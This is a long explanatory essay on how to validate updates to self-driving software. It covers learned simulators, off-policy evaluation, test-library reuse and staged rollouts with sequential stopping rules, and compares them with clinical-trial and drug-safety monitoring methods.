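In a reactive simulator, the new version can overtake a cyclist. Its decision moves the simulated car, the other road users respond, and the simulator produces the sensor data for the next moment. Engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times with small variations and run the old and new versions from exactly the same starting conditions.

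One way to build such a simulator is to shift the camera's viewpoint in a recorded scene as the car moves. Goff and colleagues found that this works only within about four metres of the recorded path. Their method also treats the rest of the scene as fixed, so a neighbouring driver doesn't react when the car swerves. The images became more flawed as the car moved away from the recorded path, and the network could use the flaws as a cue for steering back. A network that relies on this cue drives better in the simulator than on the road. To discourage this, Goff and colleagues limited how much information the network could take from each image.

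Developers increasingly use a world model instead, which is a neural network that generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's movement. Waymo (2026) uses one to create scenes that its cars have rarely or never encountered. Because a world model learns from recordings, it can also produce traffic that nobody scripted.

A world model can also produce convincing video but respond wrongly to commands. When Goff and colleagues commanded a shift of half a metre to one side, their world model moved the car less than that. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, tested two driving world models and found that the one with the more realistic video followed commanded movements less well. They trace the weakness to the training data. Human drivers rarely swerve or brake as hard as they can, so a world model has few examples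 of what happens when a car does, and it is least reliable when a new version of the driving system does something unusual.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a learned simulator. At the lowest level, the simulator's video only looks plausible. At the second, different actions lead to suitably different results. The third requires developers to state the conditions and the length of time for which the simulator's responses match reality, and to reject results from outside those limits. The fourth requires a way to tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure. The fifth requires measurements showing that good results in simulation go with good results on the road.

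Predictions of what would have happened under a different action are difficult to check because each real drive has only one outcome. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) instead runs the same scene twice in the CARLA simulator, which again means checking one simulator against another.

A simulator can hide a failure that occurs on the road, or lead engineers to investigate one that exists only in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first false confidence and the second a false alarm. It reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measure (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes), so most could not connect, for example, an unrealistic image with a wrong test result.

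### Estimating a new version's results from old records

Hawke and colleagues at Wayve called another approach, off-policy evaluation, a "particular need" for learned driving. It uses data gathered under one policy (a system's way of choosing actions) to estimate the results of another. Medical researchers do this when they use hospital records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different treatment rule.

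*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes two main approaches. The first, a form of simulation, fits a model to the records and uses it to predict the new policy's results. The second, importance sampling, keeps the real outcomes but changes how much each one counts. Suppose that in 1,000 similar left turns the old release took a tight gap in traffic 100 times, with two near misses, and waited 900 times, with none. If the new version would take the gap in 30% of such turns, each recorded turn through a gap counts three times, and the estimate is six near misses per 1,000 turns.

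Reweighting the old release's records gives the right answer only if its choice to take or refuse a gap didn't depend on how dangerous the gap was. Doctors' records have the same problem, because doctors tend to give the stronger drug to sicker patients. If the old release never took a tight gap, its records contain no such cases to reweight.

Weights become unmanageable on longer drives because they multiply across decisions. If the new version is 5% more likely than the old one to choose the recorded action at each of 200 decisions, the drive counts 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times. A few drives can then determine the estimate. A "doubly robust" estimate reduces the problem by starting from a model's prediction and using the weighted records only to correct the model's errors, but it still needs records of actions close to those the new version would take.

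Researchers could collect the missing records by making the old system occasionally try other actions. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses logged human driving to study how to choose such trials. One of its simpler comparison methods follows the human driver 80% of the time and otherwise picks a control at random. Picking controls at random is harmless in simulation but would be irresponsible in traffic. A medical researcher, by contrast, can randomise patients between two treatments that both seem reasonable, and the patients can refuse.

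### How closely simulated and real drives agree

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, drove a car through 138 intersection scenes and 75 curves and rebuilt each drive in a simulator. The correlation between simulated and real values was above 0.9 for both the car's closest distance to another vehicle and its average distance from the lane centre.

They then used extra simulated drives to sharpen the real-world average:

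estimate = real average + β × (average of extra simulated drives − average of paired simulated drives)

The factor β depends on how well the simulator predicts the real results. If it predicts them badly, β is near zero and the estimate falls back on the real average, so a poor simulator wastes effort but does little other harm. With n paired drives, k extra simulated ones and a correlation of ρ, the method multiplies the variance of the real average by

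1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

138 real drives and 781 extra simulated ones gave as precise an estimate of the average closest distance at intersections as 807 real drives. When Luo and colleagues tested a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and simulation barely reduced the number of real runs needed.

All the car's drives used the same driving policy, so the study does not test whether the correlation holds after an update. A developer could repeat the paired drives with each new version, which seems practical at this scale. But the method estimates averages of everyday quantities. A developer could not learn from only 138 drives through intersections whether the simulator predicts crashes, because a reasonably safe car would have none.

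The self-driving truck company Waabi reports an even higher figure for its simulator, a realism score of 99.7%. The score in *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) is based on the average relative distance between the paths that the same software drove in paired real and simulated scenes. Urtasun argues persuasively that comparing only totals is not enough, because a truck might brake hard equally often in both settings, but for imaginary pedestrians in one and scraps of tyre in the other. She doesn't say how many scenes the score covers, though, and the examples are mostly calm lane changes and merges. If "relative" means relative to the distance driven, an error of 0.3% over 300 metres is 0.9 metres, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

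For an update, the developer mainly needs to know whether the simulator ranks versions correctly. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested this with eight robot control policies and found a correlation of 0.989 between simulated scores and a real-world leaderboard. That is impressive, but the robots were doing tasks other than driving, and eight separately developed policies may differ far more than two successive releases do. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions may misrank one that gets into new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. For driving, Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claim that early tests in its world model, GAIA-3, closely mirror road results. A regulator should ask what correlation Wayve measured, and for which versions.

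### Closed courses, shadow mode and safety drivers

Engineers can use a closed course to test things that simulators only approximate, such as tyres, brakes and the delay between a decision and the car's response. Liu and colleagues' competency test resembles a human driving test. The car has to handle tasks such as following other vehicles and coping with drivers who cut in, at several levels of danger, and it passes or fails each run. Engineers can also drive a real car among virtual vehicles, which lets them test dangerous encounters without risking a collision with another vehicle. The main limit is the number of runs, because even 100 runs of one manoeuvre without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3%. A dummy on a rail also does not reproduce the way a pedestrian might hesitate or change their mind.

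In shadow mode, the new version runs on a car in ordinary traffic while the current release, or a human, does the driving. It receives data on current roads and weather from the fleet's sensors, so engineers can discover that it runs too slowly on the car's computer or misreads a new type of road sign. They can also collect the moments when the two versions disagree. If that happens once per 1,000 miles, a fleet driving five million miles a week produces 5,000 disagreements to sort through.

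Later recordings can settle whether a decision was right only if neither that decision nor a later intervention changed what followed, as Salako and Muhammad explain for safety monitors. A prediction that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement usually meets this condition, but a proposal to overtake does not, because the car never overtook. In that case, shadow mode has the same weakness as replay. Hospitals have a similar problem when they run new software silently alongside doctors, because the emergency that the software predicted may never happen if the doctor treats the patient in time. Shadow mode also misses hazards that both versions overlook, since the versions won't disagree about them.

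The new version first controls the car in tests with a safety driver at the wheel, and its decisions can then endanger people nearby. The driver can correct many of its mistakes, but not all. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its safety driver had been looking at a phone.

A takeover also prevents engineers from seeing what the car would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* describes how the company uses simulation to estimate this. Engineers start a simulation from the car's position and speed just before the takeover and let the same software keep driving. If the simulated car runs into the recorded path of another road user, they replace that person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Even so, 29 of the 47 contacts in the paper,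 including five of the eight most severe, came from these simulations. The counts therefore depend heavily on the model of human reactions, which gave a single response to each situation, although real people's responses vary.

### How a test library ages

Waymo adds its takeovers to a library of scenarios for testing later software. But it chose not to report how its newest software would have handled the 2019 takeovers, because Waymo had used lessons from those events to improve that software. A good result might show only that engineers had fixed those particular cases.

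Developers can overfit a system to any test they use repeatedly, even if they never train the network on the test scenarios. If they keep the changes that raise the score and drop the ones that lower it, some of the changes they keep will improve performance only on that test.

The scenario library also goes out of date. Scenarios from three years ago can't contain a type of delivery robot that appeared last spring. Suppose 2% of the dangerous situations a fleet now meets involve hazards missing from its library, and the new version fails in half of those situations. Its true failure rate is then almost one percentage point higher than the rate measured on the library, a difference nearly twice the margin in the specimen change control plan. Rerunning the old scenarios would never reveal this, so the developer has to keep adding cases from shadow mode and from the fleet.

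### Feng and colleagues' remedy for reuse

Test data for medical algorithms is expensive because experts often have to label each case. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a group that included four FDA researchers, asked how a maker could safely test many versions on the same patients' data.

They first showed the problem in simulations with 100 test cases, where the original algorithm was already the best possible and every change made it worse. A simulated developer proposed 50 changes, learned only whether each had passed, and built on those that did. Testing each change separately with a 10% error rate approved at least one worse version in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the algorithm's AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, appeared from the test to have risen by at least 0.02, but it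 had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

Their remedy is to set one error limit for the whole series, here 10%, and divide it among all the tests that might take place. These can be counted because the developer is told only "pass" or "fail" after each test. With three updates, there is one possible first test. There are two possible second tests, since the second version may depend on the first result, and four possible third tests, since the third version may depend on both earlier results. That makes seven possible tests, so if the limit is divided equally, each is allowed an error of 10% / 7, or about 1.4%.

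When a version passes, its allowance is added to the next test's. If the first update passes, the second may use 2.9%, and if that passes too, the third may use 4.3%. If an update fails, its allowance is lost. Carrying the allowance forward is legitimate because correctly approving a good version uses none of it. If the test wrongly approved a bad version, the series already contains the error that the 10% limit counts.

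For 15 updates the tree has 32,767 possible tests, and equal shares become too small to be useful. Feng and colleagues recover some of the loss by accounting for the fact that successive versions are similar and tend to share the same lucky results. Their best method also asks the developer to describe in advance how it expects to retrain. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and 15 mostly beneficial updates, this method approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with two for the standard correction. Both kept the chance of approving any unacceptable version within the limit.

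A self-driving developer could use the same accounting, but a result that says only "fail" doesn't show engineers what to fix. They would need one library of test cases to learn from and a separate, protected one for release decisions. The calculation also assumes that the test cases represent current conditions, so it doesn't account for hazards missing from them.

Under the specimen plan, the independent tester replaces only some of the hidden scenarios each month. The tester could instead draw a fresh set for every version. This would avoid reuse and let the tester include new hazards, but it takes about 16,000 new scenarios a month. The tester could generate many of them from a traffic model such as the one Liu and colleagues use, but over time a developer might still adapt its system to patterns in the model, such as simulated drivers who always brake in good time. Because one month's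 set may be easier than the last, the tester should also run the old release on the new set. After the test, the developer can add the used scenarios to its repair library.

### What early drug studies can predict

Drug developers use laboratory and animal studies much as self-driving developers use simulation, and the two methods fail in similar ways. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody intended for immune diseases, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six became critically ill within hours but survived. Researchers later found that some human immune cells carry the antibody's target while the corresponding monkey cells don't, so the animal tests could not have produced the reaction. Similarly, a simulator that leaves out spray from wet roads can't reproduce a camera failure caused by that spray.

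Drug companies have at least measured how often animal studies detect the harms that drugs cause in people. In a survey published in 2000, twelve companies pooled their records on 150 compounds that had harmed people. Animal studies had shown a corresponding harm in 71% of cases. The survey could not measure how often animal studies raise false alarms, because it included only compounds that had harmed people.

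Early trials in people are closer to driving with a safety driver, because they involve a few participants, close supervision, and doctors ready to intervene. But unlike trial participants, pedestrians near a test car have not agreed to take part. A company with monthly releases also has no large trial ahead like a drug company's Phase III, so it must rely far more on its preliminary tests.

### Scoring the predictions

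A driving developer could earn some of that trust by recording its forecasts before each release and comparing them with what the cars then do. It might forecast hard braking, near misses and minor contacts per million miles in each district, with a 90% range for each. If the ranges are well calibrated, about nine in ten will contain the later result. The developer could also count how often it correctly predicted from its tests whether a measure would rise or fall. Over 24 monthly releases, it would need at least 17 correct predictions, because guessing by coin toss would get that many right only 3% of the time.

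This works for frequent events but not for injury crashes, because too few happen between monthly releases. The score would also be one-sided, because only versions that pass the tests go into service. The developer would find out if the tests had passed a bad version, but would rarely find out if they had rejected a good one unless it also tried some rejected versions on a closed course.

Waymo's 2020 paper contains enough data for a very rough score of this kind. With a trained driver present, real and simulated contacts came to about 7.5 per million miles. At that rate, 65,000 driverless miles would be expected to produce about 0.5 contacts, and there was one collision. That result is compatible with the predicted rate, but it would also be compatible with many others, and Waymo had chosen the end date to include that collision.

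Waymo's public data page omits the predictions that the company checks against crash data. The figures from Luo and colleagues and from Waabi compare real and simulated drives by the same software, so they don't measure the accuracy of forecasts about a new release.

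## Releasing in stages and setting the rule for stopping

Even good test forecasts leave doubts that only normal service can settle, because serious crashes are too rare to show up beforehand. Koopman and Wagner describe this problem as circular, since a developer can resolve the uncertainty only by deploying the system but can't justify deploying it while the uncertainty is so large. They imagine a developer with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded driving and 10 million miles of road tests. A hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from those recordings. There may be many such hazards, and together they could cause fatal crashes far more often than once per 100 million miles.

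Their answer is to let a developer deploy with a reasonable expectation of safety, backed by as much testing as is practicable, provided it then uses field evidence to reduce the uncertainty quickly. In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of the fleet and increases the share as evidence comes in. The developer needs rules for how fast to expand and when to stop.

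### How far one safe stage supports the next

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how much further driving a period without mishaps can support. Their method, "confidence bootstrapping", uses conservative Bayesian inference, as does the method for carrying old miles over to a new release. The assessor states only a prior confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap.

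Suppose confidence that the system is fault-free starts at 90%. The other 10% covers faults of unknown severity. A very severe fault would probably have caused a mishap already, and a very mild one probably won't cause one in the miles ahead, so the worst case for the prediction lies between them. For a prediction over five times the distance driven so far, the worst case is a fault with about a 31% chance of causing a mishap in the miles already driven. If those miles had no mishaps, confidence that the system is fault-free rises to about 93%, and the chance of driving the longer distance without a mishap is at least 94%.

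For a robotaxi release, "mishap" could mean a serious injury caused by the driving software. A fleet that drives five million miles a week could put the release on 2% of its cars in the first week, 10% in the second, 60% in the third and all of them in the fourth. After the first week, the release would never drive more than five times its previous total miles in a week, and the four-week schedule would fit monthly releases.

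A growing fleet uses up its supported miles quickly. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, with 92% prior confidence, five vehicles operate for two years without a mishap. Those 120 vehicle-months support another 600 at 95% confidence, enough for the same five vehicles to operate for ten years. If the maker starts adding ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, it always has at least 15 months of supported operation left.

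Under this method, a single mishap removes all the confidence gained, and the developer must start again after any change to the software or driving conditions unless it can show that the change did no harm. A small first stage may also miss some of the districts where the whole fleet will drive.

Koopman rejects this reasoning in a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022). He argues that using a clean testing record to justify more driving exposes road users to undue risk, even when the system is "probably perfect", and that phased release of updates has the same problem. The arithmetic partly supports him. With 90% prior confidence, the chance of a mishap over all the stages could be as high as 10%. If one monthly release in ten had a dangerous fault, the public would be exposed to more than one a year. Koopman would instead base each expansion on the safety case. For example, a developer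 might have to confirm its forecast of near misses at one stage before starting the next. But this also relies on real driving to confirm the forecasts, so it reduces the risk to road users without removing it. The calculation seems most useful as an upper limit on how fast a developer may expand, once other evidence has made a serious fault very unlikely.

### Why repeated checks produce false alarms

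During a staged release, the developer will look at the results every week or even every day. An ordinary significance test allows for one look, at a sample size fixed in advance. Early results swing widely by chance, and each further look is another opportunity to catch them at an extreme. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often a researcher would find a difference between two equally good treatments, and how strict each test must be to keep the overall rate at 5%:

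| Number of looks | False alarms if each test uses 5% | Threshold that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With 100 looks the figure reaches 37%, and a researcher who never stops looking will eventually find a difference for certain.

Pocock applied the correction to a lymphoma trial with five planned looks at the data. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on three drugs and in 23 of 67 on two. The difference was significant at 5% by an ordinary test but did not meet the correction's stricter threshold of 1.58%, so Pocock considered the result interesting but inconclusive. In a survey of cancer trials, he found that 33 of 40 research teams had looked at interim results, and that 22 of the 38 teams who answered a question about stopping had no rule for when to stop.

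Trials with a fixed number of planned looks are called group-sequential. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at each look. The O'Brien–Fleming version is very strict early on, when the data are unstable, and with five looks it ends at a threshold of about 4%. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a more flexible approach called error spending. The researchers decide beforehand how much of the 5% false-positive risk they may have used at each stage of data collection, for example when they have a quarter or half of the data. They can then move a look by a few weeks without raising the overall risk above 5%.

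A Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal after stroke used error spending to decide when to stop. The researchers planned for 690 patients but stopped enrolling after the first 174 had completed 90 days of follow-up, because the treatment's advantage had already crossed the threshold for that point.

A self-driving developer could spend its error budget in the same way as miles or crashes accumulate. It would need one budget for wrongly passing a bad release and another for wrongly stopping a good one.

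### How vaccine monitors test every week

New vaccines reach millions of people within months, so health agencies can't wait for a few widely spaced checks of the data. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention works with several health care organisations, began near-real-time monitoring in 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. Analysts there commonly use a method called MaxSPRT, which *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes. At each check, they find the level of risk that best fits the data and calculate how much better it fits than no added risk. If the result exceeds a limit set before monitoring began, they declare a signal. They don't have to guess the size of the risk beforehand.

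A signal is a reason to investigate, because early data rarely allow full adjustment for differences between the people compared. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* therefore recommends following up a signal with a larger study.

A threshold cannot correct for a poor comparison. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the American team tried its method on vaccines with known risks. An older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had found the opposite. The recorded seizure rate had been changing over time, most likely because data collection was improving. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake by comparing crash records from this month's release with those from last spring.

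Late corrections can also invalidate a signal. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example in which analysts compare the four weeks after vaccination with the following eight. If the vaccine is harmless, each adverse event has a one-in-three chance of falling in the first period. Four events out of four would fall there by chance only 1.2% of the time, so the analysts declare a signal. If they later learn that one event belonged to the second period, the relevant figure becomes the chance of at least three out of four, which is 11.1%, far too high for a signal. Silva and Maro propose setting a limit beforehand on how many records may change, then choosing thresholds that still hold within that limit. Crash records need similar treatment, because a passenger may report an injury weeks after a crash that first looked harmless.

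### A test for a doubled injury-crash rate

Suppose the old release has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the developer wants to know whether the new one has the same rate or twice as many. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the developer check after every mile. The developer keeps a running score:

score = 0.693 × (injury crashes) − 0.67 × (millions of miles)

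The score is the logarithm of how many times more probable the record would be at the doubled rate than at the old one. Each crash therefore adds ln 2, or 0.693, and each million miles subtracts the difference between the two rates. The developer accepts a 5% chance of stopping a release that is as safe as the old one, and a 10% chance of passing one with the doubled rate. The limits are then

stop at ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89

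pass at ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25

A release with no injury crashes passes after 3.36 million miles. Each injury crash adds about 1.03 million miles to that distance, so a release with five crashes passes at 8.5 million miles. The developer stops the release if the fifth crash comes within the first 860,000 miles or the tenth within the first six million miles.

On average, the developer reaches a decision after about 9.7 million miles if the new release is as safe as the old one, and after about 9.2 million if its rate has doubled. A regulator might prefer to swap the two error rates, so that a release with the doubled rate passes only 5% of the time. A release would then need at least 4.3 million miles to pass.

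A simpler test would require 1.7 million miles without an injury crash. It would have the same 10% chance of passing a release with the doubled rate, but it would pass a release as safe as its predecessor less than a third of the time. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, studied Wald's test for automatic emergency braking and similar systems. They see its main advantage as being able to continue after a failure without restarting, rather than a shorter minimum distance.

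They also warn that the exact error rates hold only at the two crash rates named in the test. In this example, a release that is 20% worse than the old one passes about 83% of the time, and one that is 50% worse passes about half the time. Betschinske and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal for driver-assistance systems for the same weakness, because it did not guarantee that systems slightly worse than acceptable would fail. If a regulator will tolerate at most a 20% increase in the crash rate, the developer has to test against that increase instead of a doubling. This increases the average test distance for a release as safe as the old one to about 168 million miles.

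### The trade between speed and exposure

A fleet that drives five million miles a week covers 9.7 million miles in about two weeks if every car runs the new release, but needs about nine months if only 5% of them do. At four million miles a week, those times rise to two and a half weeks and nearly a year.

If the release doubles the crash rate, a slower test on a small share of the fleet spreads the harm over more months but doesn't reduce it. The developer still needs about 9.2 million miles to detect the problem, and over that distance the release causes about six more injury crashes than the old one would have.

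Releasing to a small share of the fleet first gives much better protection against a disastrous release. Suppose a fault raises the injury-crash rate twentyfold, and the company takes a week to collect the reports, recognise the problem and act. That week would bring about 64 extra injury crashes if the whole fleet had the release, but about three if only 5% did. A developer can therefore use a small first stage to look for severe faults over a few days, then expand quickly to a share large enough to measure moderate ones.

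### Giving cars the old or new version at random

These calculations assume that the old release's rate of 0.67 is exactly known and still valid this month, which is risky, as the seizure example shows. The company can avoid this assumption by running both releases at the same time in the same districts and assigning them to cars at random. This is easier for the company than for most device makers, because it can switch a car's software overnight, while replacing a patient's pacemaker requires surgery.

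Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, explain the benefit of running both releases at the same time with an example from Wald. Someone wants to know whether a modification makes a gun more accurate, but gusts of wind keep changing the chance of a hit. If the original and modified guns fire at the same moment, each gust affects both, and the tester can compare their hits. Similarly, if half the fleet runs each release and the two are equally safe, each injury crash is equally likely to involve either one, even during a storm that triples both crash rates.

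Lindon and Malek's test is "anytime-valid", meaning its error guarantee holds however often the developer looks and whenever the developer stops. Many such tests use a quantity called an e-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair if there is no difference to find. Here the gambler could start with $1, multiply it by 4/3 after each injury crash with the new release, and multiply it by 2/3 after each one with the old. If the releases are equally safe, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore stop the release at $20 with at most that risk of a false alarm. If the new release really has twice the crash rate, reaching $20 takes a little over 50 crashes on average, or about eleven weeks for the whole fleet.

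*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends e-values for continuous safety monitoring because ordinary significance tests become invalid when results are checked repeatedly. Software companies already use anytime-valid tests, which allow repeated checking. Netflix uses a related method to stop faulty releases automatically, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). Lindon and Malek report that a streaming company found a bug affecting about 60% of devices in less than a second, because it was counting a huge number of successful starts of films and programmes. A robotaxi fleet can use the same mathematics, but with only about three injury crashes a week to count, it will take far longer to get an answer.

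Wald's test also works for a randomised comparison if the developer scores each crash by the release involved. With the same 5% and 10% error rates and five million miles a week, the averages are approximately these:

| Share of cars on the new release | Weeks to a decision if equally safe | Weeks to a decision if crash rate doubled | Extra injury crashes if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42 | 39 | 7 |
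| 20% | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 8 | 14 |

A share of about 20% looks like a reasonable compromise, since the test takes a third of the time needed at 5%, with only about one more injury crash. But even at 50% the test takes about two months or more. A developer with monthly releases would have to release less often, stop the comparison before it could produce a conclusive result, or use a more frequent surrogate whose link to injuries remains unproven. Once every car has switched, the developer can only compare different periods, and those comparisons are harder to interpret.

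Random assignment can also go wrong. If the dispatch system sends cars with the new release on easier trips, or if that release declines difficult pick-ups, its crash rate will look too low. The company should randomise by car and day within each district, and compare all cars assigned to each release, including those that declined trips. Lindon and Malek recommend checking continuously that the numbers in each group match the intended shares, because a mismatch is often a sign of an error in the experiment. Staff who classify crashes should not know which release was driving.

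Shared background conditions cancel out only if they affect both releases equally. If the new release is worse only in heavy rain, a test during a dry month will miss the problem.

Rolling back to the old release limits the harm after a bad result. The developer has to keep that release compatible with current maps and hardware, and rehearse the switch. Rolling back also brings back any fault that the new release fixed, so in some districts it may be safer to suspend the service.

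### Who should be able to stop a release

The sponsor of a drug trial often appoints a data and safety monitoring board, made up of people who did not design or run the trial. The board reviews the interim results and recommends whether to continue. Ciolino and colleagues stress that the board should treat statistical limits as guidelines and weigh them with everything else known about the trial. It can recommend stopping before a limit is crossed or continuing afterwards, but the sponsor usually makes the final decision.

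A driving fleet needs faster decisions than a board can make. If a car drags a pedestrian, someone at the company must be able to halt the fleet within minutes, without waiting for a statistically significant result. As Koopman and Wagner say, no developer should wait for several fatal crashes before correcting a system it suspects is unsafe, and a single incident report may reveal a fault serious enough to end a release.

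An independent board would be more useful for the slower decisions, such as whether to expand from 20% of the fleet to all of it or whether to resume after a halt. A sensible arrangement would let any one of the company, the board or the regulator stop a release, but require both the company and the board to agree before it continued. A board for a driving fleet should have more than the advisory role usual in medicine, because a halt costs the company money.

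Medical boards often keep interim results confidential, because a promising trend can change how doctors treat the people in a trial. Pocock advised some secrecy for this reason. A driving company's engineers need the record of each crash to find its cause, but the company could let only the board see the running comparison between releases.

### Road users who never agreed

A robotaxi passenger who is told that the car is running a new release could choose another car, but a cyclist in the next lane cannot opt out of riding near it.

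Emergency medicine offers a partial precedent. Since 1996, American rules have allowed certain trials on patients with life-threatening conditions who cannot consent. Researchers must consult the community beforehand, publish their plans and results, and set up an independent monitoring committee. The trial must also offer participants the prospect of direct benefit. A city could reasonably ask a robotaxi company for the same consultation, publication and monitoring.

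The condition about benefit is harder to transfer. Cyclists may benefit from an update that improves cyclist detection, but they gain little from one that shortens pick-up times, so the company has a weaker case for exposing them to any risk the second update adds.

The ethical difficulty is in releasing software whose safety is uncertain, whether or not anyone calls the release an experiment. Randomly choosing which cars get it adds little to that difficulty. If the company would otherwise update every car at once, updating a random half exposes fewer people and produces better evidence.

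### When delay costs lives

Waiting for evidence can also harm people. In medicine, Ciolino and colleagues write that a large early benefit may make it "ethically imperative" to stop a trial, so that other patients can have the better treatment. The same argument applies to driving. Suppose a new release halves the injury-crash rate. It would pass the test against the known rate of 0.67 after about five million miles on average. If only 5% of the fleet runs it, that takes 21 weeks, during which the other cars have about 33 injury crashes that the new release would have prevented. If 20% of the fleet runs it, the test takes five weeks and the other cars have about seven such crashes.

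ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from an international council of drug regulators and companies, accepts that stopping early can spare participants an inferior treatment. But it warns that trials tend to stop when the data happen to be extreme, which exaggerates the benefit, and that a shorter trial may provide less evidence about safety. The exaggeration can be small, as in the Brazilian stroke trial, where the estimated benefit hardly changed after the researchers included the remaining enrolled patients. The lack of safety data is the greater concern for driving, because five million miles with few injury crashes show almost nothing about deaths or about rare failures such as missing a child behind a parked van.

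The case for releasing an update quickly also depends on the release it would replace. If robotaxis crash far less often than human drivers, the company has a reason to keep the service running and perhaps to expand it, but it can do that with the old release, so the lower crash rate is no reason to hurry the update. Hurrying is justified when the old release has a known, dangerous fault that the company can't avoid by restricting the service.

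## Finding harms after release

A fault that puts a car in danger once in 20 million miles may first appear months after a staged release has reached every car, on a road or in weather that the early stages never included. Medical regulators have long had to find such late harms, and they use several tools because no single one detects every kind of harm.

### Reports from doctors, patients and makers

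The simplest tool is a report from someone who suspects that a product has hurt a patient. In the United States, doctors and patients report voluntarily, but a drug company must pass on any serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning about it. The FDA has collected these reports in a database called FAERS, and reports about medical devices in another called MAUDE. Device makers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again, even if it hurt nobody the first time.

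Reports work well for harms that are rare and striking. American doctors began giving infants a new rotavirus vaccine in 1998, and by July 1999 a similar database for vaccines held 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage. Health officials suspended the vaccine. Researchers later estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000 infants, and the trials before approval had vaccinated only about 10,000.

Reports of suspected harm work badly when a product adds to a common harm. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, stayed on the market for five years until a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those on placebo.

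Most harms also go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug reactions in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of reactions never reached the reporting system. For devices, US government auditors estimated in 1986 that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of problems to the FDA, although they had no legal duty to report at the time. Even complete reports wouldn't give the rate of harm, because the database doesn't record how many people used the product, and fifty reports could come from a thousand patients or a million.

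### Comparing reports with other reports

Disproportionality analysis partly gets around the missing denominator. Analysts ask whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a product. Suppose the database contains these reports:

| | Liver injury | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

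Liver injury accounts for 5% of the reports about drug X and 1% of the reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is

(20 / 400) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 5

One common rule treats a ratio of at least 2 as a signal worth investigating if it is based on three or more reports and passes a statistical check against chance. Drug X's ratio of 5 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury five times as likely. If a newspaper story prompted doctors to send in 40 more reports of liver injury with drug X, the ratio would rise to almost 14 even though the drug had not changed.

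A driving company could build the same table by replacing drug X with a new release and liver injury with mistakes near school buses. It could calculate the ratio without knowing how many miles each release had driven. But the table would miss a release that doubled every kind of mistake, because every ratio would stay the same. It could also raise a false alarm. A release that went out just as schools reopened would produce more school-bus reports even if it drove no worse than the one before, because the cars would meet more school buses.

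### Health records and ordered studies

To find increases in common harms, regulators have to search the records of everyone who takes a drug. The FDA does this through Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems that it began building after Congress required such a system in 2007. The members keep their own records in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends the same program to each member, which runs it and returns mainly summary counts. The FDA can then calculate rates without collecting millions of medical files.

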